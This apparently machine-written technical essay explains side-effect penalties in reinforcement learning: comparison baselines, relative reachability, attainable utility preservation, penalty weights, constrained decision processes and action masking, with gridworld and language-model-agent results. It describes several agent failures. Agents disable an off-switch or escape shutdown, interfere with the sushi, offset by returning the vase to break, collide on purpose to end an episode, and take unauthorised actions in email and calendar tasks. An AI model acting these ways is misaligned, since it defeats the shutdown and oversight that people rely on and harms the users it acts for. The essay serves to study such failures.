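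*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite problem in training with automatically checked answers. When the experimenters restricted the penalties on unlikely words, the model's choices became more random and training collapsed. The restaurant figures suggest a reason, since a penalty on the likely B spreads the agent's visits more evenly, while a penalty on the unlikely A concentrates them. A model that learns from its own answers gets many penalties that spread its choices, and it may need some that concentrate them to keep a balance. DPO on a fixed dataset may already concentrate probability too much, because the rejected answers are often unlikely from the start.

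## Can a side-effect penalty avoid rewarding a worse substitute?

When a designer penalises an action, training shifts its probability to the other actions the agent was likely to take, and these may be worse. The designer can also penalise bad substitutes, but only those they think of. A robot that carries boxes across a room could break a vase, scratch the floor or block a fire exit, and nobody can list every harm it might do. A *side-effect penalty* doesn't need a list, because it grows with how much the agent has changed the world, whichever action caused the change. A more destructive substitute should therefore receive a larger penalty than the action it replaced.

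Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step in roughly this form:

task reward − λ · d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline state comes from the *comparison baseline*, the state or course of events with which the designer compares the result of an action. The measure d gives the size of the difference, and λ sets the penalty per unit of difference. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible changes, which would stop an agent from making omelettes because it has to break eggs. With a suitable λ, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to take a slightly shorter route across the room.

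### The vase on the belt

Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt. If nobody touches it, it falls off the end and breaks at the sixth of twenty steps. The designer rewards the agent with 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and subtracts 2 for each step at which the vase's condition, intact or broken, differs from its condition under the comparison baseline. If the agent takes the vase off and then puts it back, it breaks at the eighth step. The table gives the total undiscounted reward. In the last row, the penalty is 2, applied once for each action that changes what will happen to the vase.

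| Comparison baseline | Ignore the vase | Rescue it | Rescue it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | −30 | 50 | 24 |
| Never having acted | 0 | 20 | 46 |
| Doing nothing at this step | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Doing nothing from this step on, with a forecast | 0 | 48 | 46 |

The starting state seems to work well as a baseline here. The vase was intact at the start, so the agent is penalized if the vase breaks, whether or not the agent caused the breakage. It would therefore rescue the vase even without the 50. But suppose the vase is replaced with a plate of sushi that a customer is waiting for at the end of the belt. The agent loses 30 if the customer eats the sushi, so it takes the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. An agent with this baseline has a reason to block any change, including changes that people make.

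If the designer instead compares the world with how it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent can leave the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But without the agent the vase would have broken at the sixth step, so the agent loses 2 for every later step at which the vase is still intact. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward of 50, and put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. It happens because the baseline contains no information about which changes the designer wanted, so the agent is penalized for saving the vase as if it had done damage.

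*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a third baseline, *stepwise inaction*. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step, given everything it had already done. The penalty applies to a change only at the step when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later.

But the third row of the table shows a tie. When the agent puts the vase back on the belt, it is intact, as it would have been if the agent had waited. When the vase breaks a few steps later, doing nothing at that step wouldn't have saved it, so the agent never receives a penalty. Similarly, an agent could drop a vase from a tall building without a penalty, because by the time the vase hits the ground, nothing the agent does can save it.

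The usual remedy is to use a model of the environment to forecast what happens if the agent acts now and then does nothing, and to compare this with what happens if it does nothing from now on. In the last row, putting the vase back incurs a penalty of 2 because the forecast includes the breakage, so the agent leaves the vase in its safe place.

### Wanted and unwanted undoing

The forecast also has a flaw, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to leave the house to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The forecast for opening the door assumes that the agent then does nothing, so the door stays open and the vase breaks. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so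 closing the door would take an extra step without reducing the penalty, and the agent lets the vase break.

Comparing the world with how it would have been without the agent solves this case. The vase would have been intact, so the agent is still penalized if the vase breaks, which gives it a reason to close the door. The baseline that makes the agent return the vase to the belt therefore also makes it close the door. In both cases the agent undoes something it did earlier, but rescuing the vase was the task, while opening the door was only a means to the task.

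Krakovna and colleagues recommend this baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent unwanted undoing. The designer can reward the agent for every step at which the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue. In the belt example, a reward of 3 per step would outweigh the penalty of 2 for keeping the vase intact.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a survey by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), objects that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make other side effects worthwhile. Many tasks also have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. The survey suggests using a causal model to separate the consequences of the task from the agent's other effects, so that the agent may undo only those other effects.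 This would handle the vase and the door, but someone has to supply the causal model.

### Measuring what the agent can still do

The belt example tracked only one vase. To avoid listing everything that matters, researchers usually measure what the agent could still do after a change.

The simplest measure is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Let R(x, y) be γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. If it can't get there, R is 0. The penalty is 1 − R(current state, baseline state). One irreversible change raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has to break an egg could also set fire to the kitchen without increasing its penalty. Every irreversible substitute gets the same penalty, so the measure doesn't discourage the agent from choosing a worse one.

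Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* fixes this by considering every state the agent might want to reach:

d = average over all states s of max[R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0]

Suppose an agent has to push a box out of its way. By default it could reach all 100 states of a small world. Pushing the box sideways leaves 90 of them within reach, and pushing it into a corner leaves 40. Without discounting, the penalty is 0.1 for the sideways push and 0.6 for the push into the corner. The simpler measure gives both moves a penalty of 1 if neither lets the agent restore the original arrangement.

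The formula counts only losses, so a gain elsewhere can't offset them. If the agent swapped the sushi on the belt for a vase, its total number of options might stay the same, but it would still be penalized for no longer being able to reach the states that involve the sushi.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. The penalty for action a in state s is

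[sum over goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|] / [sum over goals of Q(s, nothing)]

and the agent receives its task reward minus λ times this fraction. For example, suppose three goals have values of 4, 3 and 3 if the agent does nothing, and 2, 3 and 5 if it acts. The changes add up to 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, and dividing by 10 gives 0.4. With Turner and colleagues' usual λ of 0.67, the action costs about 0.27.

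Because of the absolute value, the penalty also applies when the agent becomes *better* at a goal. Turner and colleagues penalized gains too in order to discourage the agent from escaping shutdown. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, so escaping the shutdown increases its ability to achieve nearly every goal. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the escape.

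In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues turned the penalty into a reward for keeping future tasks possible. Each future task is to reach some state of the world. Let n be the number of steps the agent would need to complete the task from its current state, and n′ the number it would need if it had never acted. When the environment has no randomness, the agent receives

β · D · [average over tasks of γ^max(n, n′)]

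where β sets the importance of future tasks, and D is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before that.

Because the formula uses the larger of n and n′, the agent can't earn more than it would have by default. If taking the sushi would let it complete a task in two steps, but the task would have been impossible once the customer had eaten, n′ is infinite and the reward is 0. Without this limit, the agent would earn 0.81 for the task at a γ of 0.9, giving it a reason to take the sushi.

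The reduction works in this case. Suppose a task would have taken 3 steps by default and now takes 5. With γ = 0.9, relative reachability penalizes the agent by 0.729 − 0.590 = 0.139 for the lost reachability, and the new formula rewards it by 0.590 for the reachability that remains. The two differ by 0.729, which depends only on what would have happened without the agent. This difference can still change behaviour if the agent controls when the episode ends, but the factor D prevents this. With D, a constant amount c becomes (1 − γ)c at each step before the end and c at the end, and with discounting this adds up to c however long the episode lasts. So as long as the task would have stayed equally easy by default, a penalty for losing options and a reward for keeping them favour the same policies.

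### Results in small worlds

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines and measures in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds in which the agent moves from square to square. They scaled the results so that 1 meant the best behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, because the agent took the plate off the belt. They were nearly perfect with the other two baselines. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Discounted relative reachability scored 0 when the baseline was never having acted, because the agent put the vase back. All the measures did well with stepwise inaction. In the third world, the agent could push a box either sideways or irretrievably into a corner. The simple measure of getting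 back scored 0 with every baseline, no better than no penalty, while the other two measures were nearly perfect.

A penalty can therefore be worse than having no penalty. The agent with no penalty rarely touched the sushi and nearly always left the rescued vase alone, because it had nothing to gain from interfering with either.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid a different action in each: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The table shows which agents behaved as intended.

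| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without forecast | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

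Relative reachability penalized only losses and used the baseline of never having acted. It failed in the two worlds where AUP failed when given one or the other of those features. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used stepwise inaction and absolute changes, as AUP does. So their results are better evidence for those two choices than for measuring goals instead of states.

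The auxiliary goals didn't even have to be relevant. Turner and colleagues drew the reward functions at random, and five were enough to protect the crate. They conclude that an agent's ability to achieve different goals tends to rise and fall together, so preserving it for a few arbitrary goals often preserves it for the one the designer cares about.

The 2020 future-task experiments counted unwanted behaviours per episode. In these worlds the vase stood on the shortest path to the goal. The last two worlds had coins to collect and two or three boxes that the agent could push into irreversible positions.

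| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The coins vanished when the agent collected them, so the agent could never restore the starting state, and a reward for being able to return to that state had no effect on how it treated the boxes. The future-task reward with a baseline prevented every unwanted behaviour when calculated exactly. But the exact method ran out of memory in a gridworld with three boxes, and with a network in its place, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode there.

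### A larger test

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and small disturbances can spread far. SafeLife adds an agent that earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns have no effect on the reward, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them.

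Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to SafeLife, which has billions of states. Their one auxiliary goal was to increase a number that a neural network had learned to compute from pictures of the game. They compared AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
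|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

It is strange that a penalty could increase the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have acted as a shaping reward and helped the agent learn, although they chose the auxiliary goal without reference to the task. They point out that the best possible policy may still have to give up some reward to avoid side effects, even if a policy that is still learning does not.

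They also tested a plain penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. In the second and third tasks, the agent caused fewer side effects with this penalty than with AUP, but earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, because comparing with the starting state has the same weakness here as in the smaller world.

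These results are good but limited. Turner and colleagues tested their main agents in the same environments they had trained them in. In separate runs, side effects tended to increase with the number of environments, though AUP always had fewer than PPO. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave poor results, the opposite of what Turner had found in gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why.

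### Setting the price of change

If λ is too small, the agent gains more from causing the side effect than it loses to the penalty, and if λ is too large, the agent does nothing. The range of values that avoids both problems may be narrow.

Suppose a robot earns 10 for making a delivery by a careful route and 13 for taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. The shortcut has a deviation of 0.5, while doing nothing earns 0 and has a deviation of 0. The range of penalty weights that would make the robot choose the careful route depends on how much that route changes the world.

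| Deviation of the careful route | Values of λ at which the robot takes it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 to 100 |
| 0.38 | 25 to 26.3 |
| 0.4 | None |

In the first row, the robot takes the shortcut when λ is below 7.5, because the extra reward of 3 outweighs the penalty on the extra deviation of 0.4. It takes the careful route when λ is between 7.5 and 100, and stays at home when λ is higher. In the last row, the robot takes the shortcut until λ reaches 26 and then stays at home. At 26 the careful route is worth 10 − 10.4 = −0.4, which is less than the 0 for staying at home, so any λ large enough to deter the shortcut also rules out the careful route.

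Turner and colleagues suggest, based on their gridworlds, that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that this can fail. In the second row, when the designer lowers λ from 30 to 20, the robot goes from doing nothing to breaking the vase, and the designer misses the narrow range in between. They also cite Armstrong and Levinstein's argument that the useful range can be very small in practice.

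The end of an episode also causes a problem for AUP. In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so the auxiliary Q-values fall to 0. The penalty fraction is then 1, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finishes, however little damage finishing would do. Similarly, agents in SafeLife became more cautious when λ rose to 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually during training, because an agent that faces the full penalty too early may settle on doing nothing before it has learned a careful way to work.

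Some agents learn to avoid a penalty by doing something worse than doing nothing. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small penalty on acceleration made a simulated robot move more smoothly, but a larger one taught it to collide immediately and end the episode.

No single penalty weight λ works well if ordinary actions have large and unpredictable effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot's movements may eventually change the weather. The forecast after any movement will then differ greatly from the forecast after none. A high λ keeps the robot from moving, but a λ low enough to let it move may also allow serious damage. Better forecasting makes the problem worse, because the agent can foresee more of the harmless changes. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular courses of events, since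 the weather was uncertain anyway.

### When the smaller change is the worse one

A side-effect penalty can also make the agent switch from a harmless action to a harmful one. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose operator rewards production and penalises the mass of waste. Some waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic, but the penalty depends only on its mass.

Suppose the plant can run one of two reactions or stand idle. The first makes product worth 10 and releases 6 kg of oxygen. The second makes product worth 9 and releases 2 kg of poison. The table gives the agent's reward when the penalty is λ per kilogram released.

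| λ | First reaction (6 kg of oxygen) | Second reaction (2 kg of poison) | Idle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | Oxygen |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 0 | Oxygen |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | Poison |
| 5 | −20 | −1 | 0 | Idle |

The plant is harmless without the penalty, and no value of λ improves on that. The penalty changes nothing while λ is below 0.25. Above 0.25 the agent switches to releasing poison into the river, and it continues until λ reaches 4.5, when it shuts the plant.

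The penalty in the lunch example also led the agent to a worse option, but it applied only to A. Here the designer penalises waste wherever it occurs, and the penalty is three times as large for the harmless reaction as for the poisonous one. Penalising the same effect in every option prevents a worse substitute only if that effect is what makes the options bad.

Relative reachability and AUP may do better, because poison in the river would probably stop the agent from achieving many goals, while oxygen would stop it from achieving few. But these measures concern what the *agent* can do, so poisoning a river it has no use for may leave all its auxiliary goals intact. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary values. The designer could add goals that involve the river, or give some states more weight, as Krakovna and colleagues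 suggest, but either change brings back part of the list the penalty was supposed to replace.

A penalty on every change can also discourage good side effects. If the plant could remove carbon dioxide from the air for free, the operator would want it to, but the penalty would count against doing so.

### When doing nothing is the harm

With stepwise inaction, doing nothing is never penalized. In a single choice, penalizing every other action is therefore equivalent to giving a bonus for doing nothing and smaller bonuses for actions that resemble it. This settles which alternatives the penalty rewards. Rewarding inaction works well for a cleaning robot but badly for an agent driving a car, because letting go of the wheel causes a crash.

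The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes. The penalty compares the agent's effects with that crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

AUP has a more serious problem here, because it can penalize the agent for preventing a crash. Suppose the auxiliary goals have a total value of 100 if the agent steers and 1 if it does nothing and the car crashes. The formula divides the difference, 99, by the value of doing nothing, 1. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for steering is about 66. A version that counted only losses would not penalize steering, but it would also let the agent disable its off-switch. Avoiding a crash and avoiding a shutdown both leave the agent able to do more than it could by default, and the formula uses no other information that could distinguish them.

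Comparing outcomes with a baseline in which the agent never acted doesn't necessarily help. If the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed, the car crashes in that baseline too.

Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that the baseline should represent what happens by default, and need not be safe. In their view, if doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent didn't cause it, so it isn't a side effect. Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues' view suits the sushi restaurant, where the agent is a bystander, but not the car, where an agent that is already driving can cause harm by letting go of the wheel.

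For the car, the designer could use "follow the road" as the default action. But this works only for driving, and the designer must already know a safe policy. The forecasts would also need to change. They are made as if the agent acts once and then does nothing, so when an agent considers a jump, the forecast leaves out any preparation for the landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent follow its current policy in the forecast instead.

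### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent work keeps the basic formula but changes what goes into it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction but aims to penalise only harmful changes. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is the agent's estimate of how reversible an action is, and adds a mechanism for going back after a bad step. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested that mechanism among others. Every method that had to learn without outside resets fell into an irreversible trap more often as escape became harder. An agent that learns by trial and error may have to cause damage before it can estimate how permanent the damage is.

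*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an AUP penalty above the task reward and below three other objectives, including deference to humans. According to the paper, its version works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the most direct successor to AUP. It replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from *overseers*, which can be smaller language models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action is the difference between its score and the score of a default action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a human, summed over all overseers. The agent chooses the action with the highest utility minus λ times this penalty.

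The designer no longer has to guess λ. After each action, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the price:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a safe one lowers it by 0.005, so one harmful outcome balances nineteen safe ones. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm is at most α if a high enough λ eventually makes the agent safe. They report that weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful aims in a set of coding tasks, and that the method greatly reduced ethical violations in text-based games while preserving reward. In both, the rate of violations was close to the target.

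The guarantee limits how often harm occurs, but it doesn't ensure that the agent finds the best substitute. Suppose the chemical plant uses this rule with a single overseer that scores the mass of waste, while the loss is 1 whenever poison reaches the river. If λ starts at 1, the plant releases poison, and λ rises until the plant stands idle. Then λ slowly falls below 4.5, the plant releases poison again, and λ goes back up. In the long run the plant is idle 95% of the time and releases poison the other 5%, as the designer specified. It never tries the harmless reaction, because it would choose that only if λ fell below 0.25. An overseer that detected poison would solve this. The guarantee also depends on the default action being safe, so it wouldn't cover an agent driving a car with "do nothing" as its default.

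Side effects are common in current language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and found unauthorised actions in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of successful ones. In tasks with ambiguous instructions, 38.8% of runs included one. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied such side effects in evaluations of language-model agents, though some systems block hard-to-reverse actions while the agent is running.

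The older measures seem unlikely to help with ambiguous instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to Anna, and there are two Annas in the address book. Compared with doing nothing, an email to either one adds a sent message that the agent can't recall. The deviation is about the same, so a λ high enough to prevent the wrong email also prevents the right one. The wrong email is a side effect because the user didn't authorise it, and neither reachability nor a set of random goals contains that information.

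Asking which Anna the user meant would be a better default action than doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's related proposal to judge an agent against one that always delegates to a human. But an agent also has to learn to ask, and none of the agents trained in *Small agents should know what their tools do* asked when tested on new tasks with ambiguous contacts.

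## Is forbidding an action different from penalising it heavily?

An agent that is penalised for an action will still take it whenever the action is worth more to it than the penalty takes away. A designer who never wants the agent to send the wrong email may prefer to forbid it. Philosophers have argued for fifty years over whether forbidding an action amounts to anything more than penalising it very heavily, because Joseph Raz claimed in 1975 that a reason can be defeated without being outweighed.

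### Outweighing a reason and excluding it

In one of Raz's examples, Colin has promised his wife to decide about their son's education only by what is good for the son. He is choosing between a private school and a state school, and if he pays for the private school he can't leave his job to write a book, so the book is a reason for the state school. Raz thinks Colin's promise is a reason not to act on that reason, and he calls such reasons *exclusionary*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an exclusionary reason doesn't cancel the reason it excludes or reduce its weight. Sekine (2026), in *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons*, describes its force as a power to defeat other reasons regardless of their weight.

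*The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) sets out Raz's view that some obligations combine an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason that protects it. This would explain why some unimportant promises still bind people. If you have promised to meet a friend for coffee, the coffee may matter very little, but you can't stay at home just because you would slightly prefer it.

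The main doubt is that excluding a reason may be the same as heavily outweighing it. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that we can treat Colin's promise as a strong ordinary reason, outweighed only when keeping the promise would be catastrophic. Suppose the son's interests favour the private school by 1 and the book favours the state school by 10. If the promise excludes the book, the private school wins by 1 to 0. If the promise is an ordinary reason of weight 20 for whichever school suits the son better, the private school wins by 21 to 10. The two accounts disagree only when the excluded reason weighs more than 21.

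Himma treats Raz's other examples in the same way. In one, Ann is exhausted when a friend offers her a complicated investment, and the offer expires at midnight. She turns it down because she doesn't trust her judgement, and Raz says that she has a reason not to act on the merits of the offer. Himma replies that considering the offer is itself an action, and that her tiredness is an ordinary reason against it.

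Exclusion gives the less plausible answer when the excluded reason is very weighty. Kiesewetter imagines that someone will pay you $100 if you don't act for the sake of other people's welfare today. You then see a drowning child, whom you can save only out of concern for the child's welfare. If exclusionary reasons always defeated ordinary ones, you ought to let the child drown. So a weighty enough reason must be able to defeat an exclusionary one, which makes exclusion look more like outweighing.

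Kiesewetter still thinks that there are exclusionary reasons, but that they concern people's motives. Suppose the book tips the balance of reasons towards the state school, and Colin wrongly believes that the state school is also better for his son. Kiesewetter thinks Colin should then choose it for his son's sake, which keeps his promise and follows the balance of reasons. A weight of 20 for the private school would give the opposite answer, so on this view exclusion is different from weight. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* makes a related point, that people sometimes want to make a certain kind of choice, which they can do only by basing it on a restricted set of reasons.

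The philosopher Daniel Whiting denies that anyone can act on a second-order reason, that is, a reason about reasons. In his example, Kelly goes to the pub because she promised to meet Dave there, and she acts on the promise because she will get a reward for behaving creditably. Whiting argues that people who act for a good reason deserve credit and Kelly doesn't, so she isn't really acting on her promise. Sekine replies that the principle about credit is plausible only if we already accept second-order reasons.

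Excluding a reason is also different from forbidding an option. If the diner in the lunch example excludes the food from consideration, only the queues are left, and the diner goes to C. If the designer instead forbids A, an agent that has learned only what the food is worth compares 11 at B with 10 at C and goes to B.

### A budget and its price

Designers sometimes want to restrict an action without forbidding it. In a *constrained decision process*, each action has a reward and a separate cost, and the best policy has the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a set limit.

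In the simplest case, acting has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, refraining has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.3 per step. If the agent acts with probability p, its expected reward and cost are both p, so the best policy is to act 30% of the time.

The usual way to solve such problems is to turn the constraint into a penalty. The designer charges a price λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, for each unit of cost above the budget, and the agent maximises

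p − λ(p − 0.3) = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ

| Price λ | Value of acting, after the charge | Best policy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Always act | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Any policy | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | Never act | 0 |

No penalty makes acting 30% of the time the only best policy, and neither does a reward for refraining, which is equivalent in a single choice. At a penalty of 1, the formula gives 0.3 for every p, which is what the best constrained policy earns. So the designer can use the penalty to work out how much reward is possible within the budget, but not how often the agent should act.

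This all-or-nothing result holds only if the agent maximises nothing but its expected reward. Language model training often adds a term, weighted by β, that penalises departures from a reference policy. The probability of acting then falls smoothly as the action penalty rises. If the reference policy acts half the time and β is 1, an action penalty of about 1.85 makes the agent act 30% of the time. If β is 0.1, the penalty needed for 30% is about 1.08, and a penalty of 1.2 would reduce acting to 12%. A fixed action penalty can therefore keep the agent to a set rate of acting in this kind of training, but the designer has to set it more exactly when β is smaller.

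### Letting the price move

Without such a charge, the designer can change the price as the agent goes along, with the kind of update that Overman and Bayati use for language-model agents:

new λ = old λ + η(cost − 0.3)

The penalty never falls below 0. With a step size η of 0.1, acting raises the penalty by 0.07 and refraining lowers it by 0.03. If the penalty starts at 0, the agent acts fifteen times in a row before the penalty passes 1. After that it acts three times in every ten steps. It reaches this average by switching between always acting and never acting, and never learns a policy of acting 30% of the time.

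*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with several states. An agent moves among a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. The solution is for the agent to pick one of its two possible moves at random in every state, so that it spends a third of its time in each place.

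No fixed combination of rewards makes this policy the only best one. Suppose each step at the base is worth 1. If a step in either region is worth less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If a step in one region is worth more than 1 and more than a step in the other, the agent stays there forever. If all three are worth 1, every policy is equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues think such problems are common, because constrained problems often require a policy that chooses at random, while an ordinary reward function always has a best policy that involves no randomness.

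Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the agent's state. During training, the agent learns what to do at each combination of multiplier values. When the agent is in use, a program keeps updating the multipliers, and the agent's behaviour changes with them. Each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. When the agent has neglected a region for long enough, that region's multiplier rises and the agent goes there.

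Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent meets every requirement in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward. They also tested the method on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

A more common method adjusts the policy and the multipliers together, so the agent has to relearn its behaviour each time the multipliers change. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried this on the problem with two regions, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the agent's behaviour didn't change until about 390,000. In the meantime, it fell further behind on its requirement than an agent that had already learned what to do at each multiplier value.

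### Limits on a single run

These guarantees concern long-run averages. An agent that acts fifteen times before it first refrains will eventually make up for it, which is fine if acting means visiting a region, but not if it means breaking a vase.

Suppose the designer wants at most three acts in any run of ten steps. An agent that acts with 30% probability at each step meets this limit on average, but exceeds it in about 35% of runs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds a running total of the limited quantity to the agent's state and penalises the reward when the total goes over the limit. In the example, each act earns 1, so any penalty above 1 on the fourth and later acts makes the agent act exactly three times. A fixed penalty couldn't enforce the limit if the agent had no record of how many times it had acted.

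According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Sootla and colleagues set the reward to minus infinity once the agent has broken the constraint, because they want it to satisfy the constraint with probability 1. But if every policy has even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the constraint, every policy has an expected return of minus infinity, and the agent has no basis for choosing the safer ones. With a penalty of 1,000, the same risk would lower the expected return by 0.001. The 2026 paper's method tracks how much of the constraint budget is left and uses a bounded penalty based on changes in that amount. These penalties cancel along a path, as they do in potential-based shaping.

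### Removing the action from the menu

The designer can also make an action impossible. *Action masking* does this for agents that turn scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. Before the agent chooses, a program replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. The probability of that action becomes practically zero, and the other probabilities rise so that the total is still 1. If four actions are equally likely and the program masks one, each of the others rises from 25% to 33%.

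A mask therefore shifts probability to substitutes, just as a penalty does. If the agent goes to A 50% of the time, to B 40% and to C 10%, and the designer masks A, the agent then goes to B, the restaurant with the longest queue, 80% of the time and to C 20%. An infinite penalty on A would produce the same result in training that also penalises departures from the original policy.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masks with penalties in a simple strategy game. The agent ordered a worker to gather resources, and earned a reward of 1 each time the worker harvested a resource and 1 each time it brought one back. Most possible orders were invalid, because each order had to name the square of the unit it was for, and the agent usually had only two units. A randomly chosen square contained one of them 12.5% of the time on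 the smallest map and 0.35% on the largest.

Some agents got a penalty of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid order. Others had a mask that let them select only valid units and targets. The table gives their average return at the end of training. A return of 40 means the agent gathered the nearby resources.

| Map | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 1 | Mask | Mask, removed after training |
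|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

In nearly every case, the penalised agents almost stopped giving orders to squares without a valid unit, but on the three larger maps they gathered hardly anything. Agents with a mask found their first reward within the first 0.08% of training time, while penalised agents on those maps took between 0.4% and 3.4%.

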